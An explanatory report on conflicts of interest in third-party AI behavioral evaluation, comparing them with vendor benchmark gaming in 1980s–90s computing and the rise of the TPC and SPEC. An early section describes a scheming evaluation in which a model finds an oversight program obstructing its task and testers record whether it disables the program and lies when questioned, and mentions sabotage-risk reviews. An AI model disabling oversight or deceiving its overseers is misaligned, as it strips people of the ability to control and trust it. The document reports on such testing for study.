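# Commercial incentives and credibility in third-party AI behavioral evaluation

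## What is third-party behavioral evaluation, and who pays for it?

Third-party behavioral evaluation is the testing of an AI model's behavior by an organization that neither built the model nor is buying it. The evaluator tries to find out whether the model lies to its users, flatters them, breaks its operator's rules or evades human supervision. OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, and other AI developers use them too. Governments have also begun to rely on such testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes several American state laws from 2026, including an Illinois statute that will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028.

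The Illinois statute, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires a developer to "annually retain a third party", so the developer does the hiring. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside testing that no law requires also typically happens because a developer opts in, or commissions and pays for it. People want outside evaluators because they are supposed to have no stake in the result, but these evaluators nearly always need something from the company they are testing. Computer buyers had a similar problem from the 1970s on, when manufacturers ran the speed tests on their own machines.

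### What the tests measure

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization operating it. "Benchmark" is a narrower term for a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems on equal terms. An evaluation may consist of running a benchmark, or of a specialist spending two weeks trying to talk a model into something it should refuse.

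A capability test measures what a model is able to do. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, contains problems that arise when laboratory work with viruses goes wrong, and the score indicates how much practical help a model could give. A behavioral evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it could act either way. Apollo Research, a London evaluator, has built several for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that the model's operators have not approved. In one, the testers give the model a task and leave among its files a document revealing that an oversight program obstructs that task. They record whether the model switches the program off and whether it answers truthfully when questioned afterwards. Many models are able to switch the program off, so the behavioral finding is how often they do it.

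A single success on a capability test shows that the model can do the task, whereas a behavioral test measures how often the model does something under particular conditions. A clean behavioral test shows only that the testers saw no misconduct in the cases they tried. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst behavior an evaluation uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the system might do. "The model passed outside safety testing" could therefore mean that it lacks a dangerous skill, or that it has the skill and did not use it during the tests. This ambiguity is one reason for reports to state which claim the test setup was meant to examine, as OpenAI recommends in its guidance on trustworthy third-party evaluations.

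Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that outside assessments with access to non-public information focused mainly on capabilities, with a growing share on what they call propensity, such as a tendency to deceive.

### Developer, customer, outsider, auditor

A developer tests its own models before anyone else can. It has the best access and knows the system best, but it also has an interest in results that let the product ship. A customer, such as a bank choosing a model for its call center, has good reason to want accurate results, but it tests for its own use and seldom has cause to publish them. A third party can, in principle, produce results that everyone can use.

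Definitions of "third party" vary, though. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, counts testers under contract to a developer as second parties and reserves "third party" for independent outsiders. By that definition, a fair amount of what the industry calls third-party testing would not qualify. Developers commonly use a wider definition that includes hired outsiders and doesn't specify how independent they must be.

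An evaluator runs tests on a model, whereas an auditor examines a company's records, practices and claims, and reports whether the claims are true and the practices meet a standard. One organization can do both. METR, a nonprofit in California, evaluates AI models by measuring how long a task they can complete on their own. It has also reviewed a report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed the risk of sabotage by its own systems. For that review, METR saw an unredacted version of a relevant document and could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues place the review among the first frontier AI audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They add that developers have rarely made safety claims specific enough for an auditor to verify.

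Legislators have added another term, "independent verification organization" (IVO), for a licensed, expert-led body that checks AI systems against set criteria. California created a framework for designating IVOs in September 2026, but it does not require developers to use one.

### Kinds of evaluator

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred full-time employees work on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI (roughly, the most capable general-purpose systems), mostly in specialized nonprofits and government institutes.

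Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce rely largely on donations. For-profit testing firms include Irregular, a security company that assessed the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5. Arena, formerly LMArena, runs a leaderboard that ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. It also sells evaluation services to developers. Scale AI mainly sells training data to developers, but it also publishes rankings from its own tests.

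Consultancies entered the field later. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, mentions the defense contractor Booz Allen as one of many firms that evaluate AI systems for clients. Such a firm may work for both a model's buyer and its developer.

Taxes fund government institutes, the best known of which are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They don't need fees from developers but still rely on their cooperation, since developers have mostly given them early access voluntarily. UK AISI considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

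Industry consortia are the last group. MLCommons, whose members include chipmakers and AI developers, publishes a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading developers, issues guidance on how its members use outside testers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists "supplementation", where outside experts extend the developer's own testing staff, among the accepted uses. This work is useful but closer to contract labor than to independent scrutiny, and a reader who sees only an outside firm's name in a safety report may not know which the firm provided.

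Writing a test and running it are also separate jobs, though *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the boundary as sometimes blurred. A developer can run a test that a university wrote, and a nonprofit can run one that a developer paid for.

### How a developer can reward or punish an evaluator

Payment is the most obvious way a developer could influence an evaluator. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, as direct payment or as credits toward the cost of using its models, and that some decline. No payment depends on the result. That rules out paying for a favorable result, but it doesn't govern whether the evaluator gets hired for the next model.

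Testing a large model over thousands of long conversations is expensive, and an evaluator on a small budget may be unable to do it properly without credits or free access. This kind of support is easy to overlook because it looks harmless. Transluce accepts computing credits and promises to disclose them in the research that used them.

An evaluator may also have other contracts with AI developers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, discloses its larger clients on its website. OpenAI hired it to develop FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and later to audit the benchmark's data. Google DeepMind hired it to evaluate a mathematics system on FrontierMath. These are capability tests, but an evaluator of honesty could also have two competitors as clients.

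Ownership goes deeper than a contract. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, so a developer now holds nearly half of a company that ranks developers' models. The prospect of a sale can matter as well, since founders who hope that a developer will one day acquire their testing firm have a reason to stay on good terms with the likely buyers. A group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum has tried to draw a line here. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) ask, as a minimum, that developers neither own nor govern the organizations that test them from the inside, that the two have no other significant business together, and that no reward depend on the findings. (Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer with something close to an employee's access, are a recent experiment; OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it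 would take staff from four organizations, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) relates.)

Nonprofit evaluators can receive donations from AI developers' employees even when they take no money from the developers. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. It took nothing from the companies themselves. Transluce also refuses funding that carries editorial control, holds no equity in developers, and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. These are serious precautions, but more than a third of Transluce's revenue still came from people working for companies it might have to criticize.

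In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman is more critical of this arrangement. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman does not show that any of this altered a finding, and says the concern is more about the structure and how it looks to the public than about anyone's intentions. Curi reports a case of the kind that concerns critics. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials correctly add that the research community has always been small, but that does not solve the problem. In a second essay,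 *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard does not cover pending job offers and cannot address the hope of future access.

That last channel is probably the strongest, because it affects even evaluators who refuse money. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but it still needs their permission to test unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could endanger access to the next model. Researchers who probe models without an invitation face more direct pressure. They risk losing their access or receiving legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Developers can also limit how long evaluators have. Brundage and colleagues report that assessment windows rarely exceed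 a few weeks and often shrink to days.

A developer can also reward an evaluator with attention. Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers boost some findings by choosing which evaluators to give access to and what to feature in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing and safety. In Leicht's example, somewhat frightening capability results can suit a developer because they advertise a powerful product. A finding that the model deceives its users has no such appeal, so commercial pressure on behavioral tests should mostly push toward leniency.

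### Who funds the tests in system cards

The 2026 paper *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* offers a first count of who conducts and funds the evaluations that developers cite. It traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organization that carried it out, and then to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, developers conducted 68% internally.

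That leaves about 166 for everyone else, or a little over two per system card. The researchers call the visible third-party layer thin. The same outside organizations recur across developers, and some developers help fund the organizations that evaluate them. The evaluators' funding comes from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government funders, and it is significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance.

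Concentrated funding gives a handful of funders a large say in which kinds of misconduct anyone looks for, and several evaluators could lose income at once if one funder changed course. The concentration doesn't prove bias, since a new field with few willing donors would have it even if every donor were scrupulous.

The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, as the researchers say. It is also limited by what developers report. Developers decide which evaluations to cite, and some do not name their testers, so nobody can trace those testers to a funder. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessment without identifying the assessors. The 68% figure is a share of citations and does not measure the money, time or access behind each test, so a quick check may count as much as a month-long investigation.

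### Why a lenient result looks like a true one

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it has a duty to judge fairly and also something to gain from a particular verdict. Behavioral testing involves many small decisions, such as how many conversations to run, how hard to press the model, whether an evasive answer counts as a lie and how to word the summary. Even an honest tester who wants to be invited back can lean the same way on each of them without noticing. A sensible test, from the METR conflict policy that Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

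In a client-pays arrangement, the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. In credit rating, this is called issuer-pays, because the issuer of a bond pays for its rating. The company's power to choose matters more than the fee. If one evaluator is strict and another is lenient, clients will tend to rehire the lenient one, and the strict one must relax its standards or find other work. Economists have measured an effect of this kind among pollution auditors in India.

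Selective reporting, which means publishing only the favorable results, can mislead readers even when every test was honest. Suppose a model ought to fail, but each evaluator has a 20% chance of passing it by luck. A developer that commissions five independent evaluations has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵). If it publishes only a passing report, readers see genuine work by a competent tester. Contracts can make it easy to leave out unfavorable results. OpenAI's published sample terms require the evaluator to get written approval before publishing, and they make both the evaluator's work product and the contract terms confidential. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has cleared reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. Outsiders cannot know what, if anything, it declined to clear.

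A buyer may not be able to detect a lenient evaluation by reading the report closely. Suppose a model lies in one conversation out of 200, which would add up to many lies in a product with millions of users. An evaluator who runs 100 independent test conversations has about a 61% chance of seeing no lies (0.995¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 conversations, the chance drops below 1%. In either case, an evaluator who sees no lies can truthfully report observing no deception. The number of conversations would show which test was weaker, but Brundage and colleagues find that public reports often omit such details. Even a reported count would not help much if the questions were too easy.

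Buyers are also slow to discover a model's faults through use. Someone who buys a slow computer notices within a week, but someone who buys a model that occasionally misleads people may never connect a bad decision with a false answer. By the time complaints accumulate, the developer may have changed the model. A regulator is in little better position unless it can repeat the test, which requires its own access, staff and computing power. Otherwise, favorable reports from strict and lenient evaluators look the same to it.

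## What went wrong when computer makers ran their own benchmarks?

Computer buyers in the 1980s relied largely on speed figures from the manufacturer, which picked the test, ran it on its own machine and decided what to print in the brochure. No industry body set rules for these figures until 1988. Dixit opens *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* by equating the figures' reputation with that of election promises.

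### What MIPS, Whetstone and Dhrystone measured

MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second. Counting instructions was a poor way to compare different designs, because one machine's instruction may do the work of several on another. By the late 1980s many vendors used "mips" as a relative rating instead. The VAX 11/780, a minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), was rated at 1, and a 20-mips machine was supposed to run everyday programs about 20 times as fast. Mashey (1988), in *MIPS Performance Brief 3.5, October 1988*, a report by a computer maker also called MIPS, concedes that "20 times" meant anything from 15 to 25. The rating also depended on which programs the vendor had timed.

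Whetstone and Dhrystone were synthetic benchmarks, small programs that imitate the mix of operations in real software without doing a useful job. Whetstone, from 1976, consists of ten modules of numerical calculation and mostly measures how fast a machine handles the floating-point numbers used in science and engineering. Reinhold Weicker of Siemens published Dhrystone in 1984 to cover work with whole numbers and text. Each pass executes about 100 statements. Roughly half assign a value to a variable, a third control what happens next, and the rest call procedures, a mix meant to be typical of systems programming. The score is the number of passes per second. In *PDS*, Aburto divided it by 1,757, the reference score for the VAX, to get a mips rating.

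Both programs were popular because they were easy to share and quick to run. But they were small enough to fit in a processor's cache, the fast memory beside it, so they barely tested the slower main memory that large programs depend on.

### How a compiler could raise the score

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular machine, and a good one removes unnecessary work. Suppose a benchmark repeats a loop a million times, and each pass multiplies two numbers and stores a product that is never used. A simple compiler keeps the multiplication, so the machine performs it a million times. An optimizing compiler detects that no later step reads the product and omits the multiplication. If another calculation gives the same answer on every pass, the compiler can move it before the loop so that the machine does it only once. The loop then does much less work, but the score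 still counts a million passes. Cutting the running time by a fifth this way raises the score by a quarter (1/0.8).

Weicker (1988), in *Dhrystone Benchmark*, reports that compilers had been removing so much of Dhrystone that scores risked becoming meaningless. The compilers were removing calculations whose results were never used. This speeds up ordinary programs far less, since programmers seldom write such calculations. The revised version prints its variables at the end, so a compiler can no longer treat them as unused.

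Compilers could also take shortcuts with text. Dhrystone copies and compares strings of characters, and the standard C routines for this examine a string byte by byte until they reach the marker that ends it. When the string to be copied is a constant, its length is known at compile time, so the compiler can safely generate code that copies several bytes at once. Weicker accepted this because real programs benefit too. When two strings are compared, however, their lengths and positions in memory are not known in advance. A compiler that made assumptions about them would produce fast code that worked on Dhrystone but could fail in other programs. People on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, reported that some C compilers had a "Dhrystone switch" that did this, though Weicker could not confirm it. Such a switch would be a clear example of what the industry came to call a benchmark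 special, a product feature whose main purpose is to raise a score.

Mashey shows how much the compiler affected scores. One MIPS machine, the M/120-5, ran 18,700 Dhrystones per second with optimization off and 29,200 with full optimization. At 1,757 Dhrystones per second to the mips, the same hardware could be rated at 10.6 or 16.6 mips. On Weicker's revised program, the gap between the two settings shrank from 56% to 42%. Some of the gain was surely real, because many of these optimizations also speed up useful software, but a buyer who saw only the score could not tell how much.

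### TP1, a banking test without tellers

Banks and airlines cared less about raw calculation than about transactions, the small updates that record a deposit or a booking. *Not just correct, but correct and fast* (DeWitt and Levine, 2008) traces the standard transaction test to a large bank that wanted to put 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts online in the early 1970s. The bank asked to buy a system that could handle 100 transactions per second. IBM based an internal benchmark, TP1, on this kind of work. TP1 changes a customer's balance, adds a line to a history file, and updates the records of the teller and the branch.

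TP1 later leaked into general use, and from the mid-1980s computer and database vendors based their advertising on it. They ran it in batch mode, taking transactions from a queue, with no terminals, no network and no people pausing to think. At the bank, 10,000 tellers would have shared those 100 transactions per second, each sending one about every 100 seconds. The computer would have had to keep thousands of terminals connected, receive their messages and send back filled-in screens. In a batch run, it could use nearly all its processing power for the database, which raised the number of transactions per second. Vendors could also leave the terminals and communication equipment out of the price.

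Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, adds that the test was poorly defined and that nobody supervised it. Vendors could write their own versions, so a rival needed the program, the settings and the exact equipment to check a figure, but usually had only an advertisement.

### Jim Gray's better test

Jim Gray, a database researcher at Tandem Computers, wrote a stricter version called DebitCredit. The trade magazine *Datamation* published it on April 1, 1985, in an article condensed from the technical report *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power* (1985) by "Anon et al." Gray had two dozen contributors, many of whom worked for vendors, and he kept all the contributors' names off the article to protect them.

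DebitCredit put the terminals and the network back into the test and reported price along with speed. The bank had received bids of $5 million and $25 million for a system to handle 100 transactions per second, which came to $50,000 and $250,000 per transaction per second. Gray wanted every result to include this figure, based on the system's five-year cost, including maintenance. Shanley calls this the total system cost, but the 1985 definition covered only the hardware and software in the machine room, and left out terminals, communication lines, programming and staff. The Anon paper estimates that the items it counted made up about a fifth of the cost of owning a system, and defends the choice by saying that anyone could add up the prices in a vendor's price book.

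The specification described what the transaction had to accomplish and left the choice of machine and code to the vendor, so any company could take part. It also required the database to grow in proportion to the speed claimed. A vendor claiming 100 transactions per second needed a database of 10 million accounts, about a gigabyte of data, when a computer typically had 2 to 4 megabytes of memory. Without this rule, a vendor could have shrunk the database until it fit into memory and avoided slow disk access.

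Finally, 95% of transactions had to get a response in under one second. Without this limit, a vendor could have reported high throughput while customers waited at the counter, because a machine with a long queue never sits idle.

The Anon paper gave results for five unnamed systems, ranging from 1 to 400 transactions per second, all from vendors testing their own products. Customers typically reported costs three to five times as high and a small fraction of the speed. The paper offers the charitable explanation that vendors tuned their systems perfectly for the test, while customers were busy just getting theirs to work.

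### Why the better test did not help

DebitCredit's written rules closed several loopholes, but no one had the authority to disqualify a result. According to Shanley, vendors often dropped key requirements between 1985 and 1988 and went on publishing extraordinary figures for both TP1 and DebitCredit. Following the scaling rule meant buying many disks to hold a full-size database, so a company that complied spent more and got a lower score. A manager at IBM remarked that vendors might not be following the rule because of the disks it required.

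A dispute between DEC and IBM, reported by the trade publication Tech Monitor, shows how little an outsider could learn from computer makers' benchmark results. DEC published DebitCredit tests, audited by an outside firm, in which an IBM 9377-90 processed 5.0 transactions per second. IBM hired its own consultant, who got 17.1 from the same model. DEC objected that IBM had used 10 terminals for each transaction per second, while DEC had used 100. IBM reran the test DEC's way and got 15.8.

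The number of terminals therefore explained less than a tenth of IBM's figure, and a threefold gap remained. DEC had promised a report on its method but had not released it, and complained that it had not seen full details of IBM's. Each side had chosen its own outside expert, and without the configurations nobody else could tell which side was right. IBM also promoted its own benchmark, RAMP-C, but kept the detailed specification secret. It criticized Unisys for publishing RAMP-C figures for a new machine.

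Some vendors ran their benchmarks more openly. In 1987, Gray ran a DebitCredit test at Tandem that reached 208 transactions per second. He had Tandem issue a full disclosure report and submit to an independent audit, though other vendors were not obliged to do the same. The TPC, the industry council that later adopted both practices, credits Gray with introducing them.

### The DeWitt clause

For a short time, independent tests corrected the vendors' figures. David DeWitt, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill at the University of Wisconsin built a benchmark of 32 database operations, such as finding records, combining tables and making updates. They ran it on several commercial products and published the results in 1983, naming the products. Oracle's database was among the slow ones.

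In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, DeWitt recalls that the head of one company complained repeatedly to the department chairman that the test had treated its product unfairly. In a later interview with eWeek, DeWitt identified the executive as Larry Ellison of Oracle and quoted his demand as "You have to fire this guy." The university did not fire him. These details rest on DeWitt's memory, but the vendors' next step is written into their contracts. Oracle and most of its competitors, with the notable exception of IBM, added a license term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without permission. People in the trade call it the DeWitt clause.

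The DeWitt clause remained in use. *The Truth About the TPC* (Moran, 2003) quotes Microsoft's version, which required "prior written approval" before anyone disclosed a result, and notes similar terms at Oracle, Sybase and Informix. Vendors were reluctant to sue because a lawsuit would have looked terrible, but a researcher without a legal department might not want to rely on that. OpenAI's sample terms for outside testers contain a comparable approval requirement, but a DeWitt clause reaches further because it binds every customer, not only the people a company has hired.

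Vendors defend such clauses by arguing that benchmarking is difficult and outsiders will get it wrong. The Wisconsin test did have a serious gap, because it simulated a single user and could not show how a database performed with many people using it at once. Small Datum (2021), a blog on database performance, acknowledges that outsiders make mistakes but argues that the benefits of open testing outweigh them, and the early history supports that. DeWitt reports that vendors fixed the weaknesses the benchmark had exposed, and that the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. When DeWitt's group and others later designed tests for many users, they avoided comparing products, and vendors ignored the results.

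Some companies have since dropped the DeWitt clause. In 2021 Databricks published a strong benchmark result for its own database and a weaker one for that of its rival Snowflake. It then removed its own clause, announcing the change in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for database benchmarking* (2021). Dicken reports in *Transparency in benchmarking* that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests.

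### Five separate failures

Each of the problems before 1988 needed its own remedy. Even a perfect benchmark, for example, would not have stopped a vendor from running it on six configurations and advertising only the best result.

| Failure | Example | What an outsider needed in order to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test | Dhrystone's unused calculations; TP1 without terminals | The test program and the compiled code |
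| Altered test | DebitCredit without its costly requirements | A referee able to compare the run with the specification |
| Unpublished configuration | 5.0 and 17.1 transactions per second for one IBM model | A full record of equipment and settings |
| Selective reporting | A mips rating based on the most flattering benchmark | The results that the vendor left out |
| Suppressed outside results | The DeWitt clause | Permission to publish |

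### Why honest vendors wanted rules

Exaggeration also hurt the companies that avoided it. MIPS rated its M/120-5 at 12 mips, based on large programs that resembled its customers' work. Mashey observes that many competitors took their ratings from whichever benchmark suited them, and that some quoted estimates for machines they had not yet built. By that standard, according to the brief, the M/120-5 was a 19-mips machine. Advertising 12 therefore made it look more than a third slower than it would have if MIPS had exaggerated too. The lower rating was also hard to verify, because the programs behind it were proprietary.

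Skeptical buyers did not solve this problem. If buyers take a third off every claim, a vendor that inflates 12 to 18 gets credit for 12, while a vendor that reports 12 gets credit for 8. Shanley describes vendors' frustration that competitors' claims were ruining the whole industry's credibility, including their own. Companies also had to spend engineering time tuning for popular benchmarks or concede them to rivals.

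A vendor that reformed alone would have been at a disadvantage, because its competitors would have kept their higher numbers. An honest company gained more from rules that bound everyone than from a better score under the old system. In August 1988 eight companies formed the TPC to set such rules, and in October four workstation makers, including MIPS, founded a second consortium, SPEC, to set them for measuring processor speed.

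## How did industry consortia curb benchmark gaming, and where did they fail?

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) dealt with database systems, and the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) dealt at first with processors and compilers. In both, competing vendors wrote the benchmarks, set the conditions for an official result and handled complaints about one another. They wrote most of their rules after a dispute had exposed a gap in the existing ones.

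### Who sits on the committees

SPEC incorporated on November 14, 1988. In SPEC's history of its first 30 years, John Mashey of MIPS, one of the founders, recalls that performance engineers were sick of being "hassled with dumb benchmarks". SPEC is now a nonprofit with more than 120 members, but smaller, more commercial groups within it develop each benchmark. The Open Systems Group, which is responsible for the processor tests, has 54 members on SPEC's current list. Nearly all of them are companies that sell computing products or services. Most universities and research institutes are listed separately as associates.

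According to SPEC (2026), the committee behind its latest processor benchmarks includes eleven companies, among them AMD, Intel, Arm, Nvidia, Dell and IBM. The committee considered more than 70 applications and turned 38 of them into 52 benchmarks. SPEC sells the package for $3,000 to new customers and $750 to qualified nonprofits, and gives it to accredited academic institutions for free.

Each full member of the TPC pays annual dues and appoints one director. Members vote on new benchmarks, on who may audit results and on whether a disputed result stands (TPC, 2024). A member more than 30 days late with its dues loses its vote. Any company that submits a result, member or not, also pays a filing fee. The companies under test therefore fund the TPC, but many rivals share the cost, so a single vendor has less leverage than a client that pays for an evaluation by itself.

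Rivals can police one another because one company's inflated figure costs the others sales. They also already employ engineers who can read a configuration record and recognize a trick, while a trade magazine or a customer would have to hire them. A company that argues for a loophole also knows that its competitors will be able to use it.

### Run rules and full disclosure

The TPC released its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989, turning the DebitCredit banking test into a standard it could enforce. The vendors relaxed some of Jim Gray's requirements. They required 90% of transactions to finish within two seconds, where Gray had wanted 95% in under one, and settled on 10 simulated terminals for each transaction per second, the number IBM had used in its dispute with DEC. They were stricter than Gray in other respects. The terminals now counted toward the system's price, and vendors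 had to show that the database kept its data correct and recoverable, so that they could not report a peak speed that no business could sustain.

Shanley, who wrote the TPC's own history of its first decade, says the TPC also required all test data to be made public. Every result needed a published "full disclosure report" that gave the configuration, settings and data in enough detail for a rival to check it. The current policies require enough detail for another member to recreate the result. They also let competitors copy the disclosed code and tuning for their own TPC tests, so a clever setting does not stay a private advantage for long.

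SPEC similarly set run rules, the conditions a test must meet for its result to count as official. SPEC supplies the programs as source code, which testers may alter only in very restricted circumstances, and the tester supplies the computer and compiler. Under the rules for SPEC's 2026 suites, a tester either runs each program three times and reports the median time, or runs it twice and reports the slower time. Every component must be available to ordinary customers, which rules out a compiler that exists only in the vendor's laboratory.

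The rules also require a "base" score, for which the tester builds all the programs in a suite with one common set of compiler options. Testers may also report a "peak" score, for which they can choose different options for each program. The base score is meant to approximate what customers would get if they cared about speed but had no time to tune every program.

SPEC publishes detailed reports of benchmark results. A report on an xFusion server (SPEC, 2023) lists the compiler's build date, every optimization setting, the firmware version and the model number of the memory modules. A competitor who doubts the score can buy the same parts and rerun the benchmark.

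Even with rules that made results comparable, TPC-A scores overstated progress. The first result, in July 1990, was 33 transactions per second, and the highest ever recorded was 3,692, about 111 times as many. Shanley says real systems did not improve that much. The first test was hardly optimized, and some of the increase came from better hardware and from fixing faults that the benchmark had exposed. The rest came from vendors learning from one another how to raise their scores. Still, by the mid-1990s buyers could compare 115 systems that had all run the same test.

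### Challenges and advertising

Vendors began complaining about one another's TPC results as soon as the first ones appeared. They could now read a rival's full disclosure report, but nobody was responsible for settling disputes over errors they found in it. During 1990 and 1991, the TPC gave that responsibility to its Technical Advisory Board, which until then had only offered advice.

The board now has seven members, each from a different company. A company that objects to a result writes to the vendor, which has seven days to reply. If the reply does not settle the matter, the board hears both sides and makes a recommendation, and the full membership votes. A result is noncompliant if its violations change the speed or the price-performance figure by more than 2% in total, or if any violation would make the database work incorrectly in the business it is supposed to represent, whatever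 the effect on the score. The TPC then removes the result from its list, and the vendor must stop using it in marketing. Withdrawing a result early does not end the review.

Some of the TPC's rules favor its member companies. Board members may vote on cases that involve their own employer. If no one challenges a result during the review period, it can be challenged later only for fraud, serious violations, or problems with price or availability. The TPC defends this time limit by saying that results soon lose their commercial relevance and that its resources are limited. Shanley describes the original board as also open to challenges from the public, but the 2024 procedure refers to the challenger as a member company.

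By the spring of 1991, vendors were making misleading claims about valid TPC results, a practice the trade called "benchmarketing". In June the TPC adopted fair use rules, under which it expected anyone citing a result in publicity to be accurate and reasonably complete. Today a claim must carry a date and a link to the result, and a knowledgeable non-expert must be able to verify it from public information.

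The fines for breaking these rules are small, usually $500 to $2,000 for a major violation and at most $10,000 for a member with another major fair use violation in the previous four years. Shanley reports that companies were spending hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars on running TPC tests, so a fine alone would hardly deter them. The TPC can also announce the violation in a press release or start proceedings to expel the member, which a vendor might mind much more. Shanley credits the rules with stopping blatant misuse of the TPC's name, but concedes that reporters and users still thought the organization was too soft on advertising.

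### Oracle's discrete transactions

In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database solely to inflate its TPC-A results. The option, called discrete transactions, sped up very short transactions by holding back their changes until the end and skipping the records a database normally keeps for undoing them. TPC-A consisted entirely of short, simple transactions. Standish argued that a typical customer would not use the option, and that it was therefore a benchmark special that violated the spirit of the TPC.

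Oracle vehemently rejected the charge. The TPC required commercially available software, and the option was part of Oracle's commercial product. Oracle also argued that it could not have violated a ban on benchmark specials or the spirit of the organization, because no rule mentioned either. Shanley grants that this defense had some justification. But *Network World* ran a headline on May 17 reporting that the option discredited TPC-A as a benchmark.

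The TPC never ruled on the accusation or formally discussed whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special. Instead, in September 1993 it passed Clause 0.2, which prohibits any system, product, technology or pricing whose primary purpose is to improve TPC results "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications". The clause took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994. Oracle decided not to test its option against the new wording and had withdrawn all its results by October. It remained a TPC member and, according to Shanley, a strong supporter.

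This was a reasonable way to treat Oracle, since punishing a company under a rule that did not yet exist would have been unfair, but it was less useful to buyers. Oracle's results had remained official for up to a year and a half after the accusation, and customers never learned whether the option would have helped them. The episode also suggests that rivals cannot always be relied on to police each other, because the public charge came from an outside consultancy even though Oracle's competitors had the disclosure reports and a board to complain to.

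Clause 0.2 is broad enough to cover tricks nobody has thought of yet, but the TPC must judge a product's primary purpose to apply it. A vendor can nearly always point to some customer who might benefit. A feature that speeds up the benchmark by half and one real program only slightly is hard to classify.

### Auditors chosen by their clients

The Oracle affair persuaded the TPC that challenges came too late. By the time anyone could object to a result, the vendor had already advertised it, and removing it from the list would not recover a competitor's lost sales. In September and December 1993, the TPC therefore created a group of certified auditors who had to approve each result before the vendor could submit or publicize it.

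To become a TPC auditor, a candidate normally has to score at least 85% on a written exam, complete an apprenticeship, pass an interview and win a vote of the membership. The vendor picks an auditor from the TPC's list, negotiates the fee and pays it directly. This client-pays arrangement gives auditors the usual incentive to be lenient, but it has unusual protections. The TPC controls the list and can revoke a certification. Auditors are expected to interpret ambiguous rules conservatively and to tell one another regularly about their decisions, which makes it harder for one of them to quietly offer easier terms. After publication, the vendor's competitors also check the result for mistakes.

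The auditor mainly checks whether the vendor's method complies with the specification. The vendor vouches for the truth of the information it provides, and the auditor may choose whether to verify it. If the vendor abandons a test, the auditor cannot disclose what went wrong without the vendor's consent. Auditing therefore does not prevent selective reporting, because a company can withhold any result it dislikes. Shanley judges the auditors very effective at stopping bad results before publication, but does not say how many they stopped.

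SPEC has never adopted this system for its processor tests. Under its 2026 rules, SPEC openly assumes that testers are honest and relies on others being able to reproduce their results. Its committee reviews results before they appear on the SPEC website, but testers may publish elsewhere without review if they follow the rules.

### Matrix300 and worn-out tests

SPEC's first suite, released in 1989, contained ten programs. For each one, SPEC divided the running time on a VAX 11/780 by the running time on the machine being tested. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios. One of the programs, matrix300, multiplied large matrices and spent nearly all its time in a tiny part of its code. SPEC included it to stress main memory. By 1991 vendors had compilers that divided the matrices into blocks small enough to fit in the processor's cache, so the processor seldom had to wait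 for memory. Matrix300 then ran many times faster, which raised the overall score.

If a machine runs all ten programs as fast as the VAX, every ratio is 1, so the geometric mean is 1. If a new compiler then makes matrix300 ten times faster and doesn't change the speed of the other nine programs, the product of the ratios becomes 10, and its tenth root is 1.26. The machine's score has risen by 26%. An ordinary average would have risen by 90%, so the geometric mean limited the damage, but a 26% increase could easily sway a buyer choosing between two similar machines.

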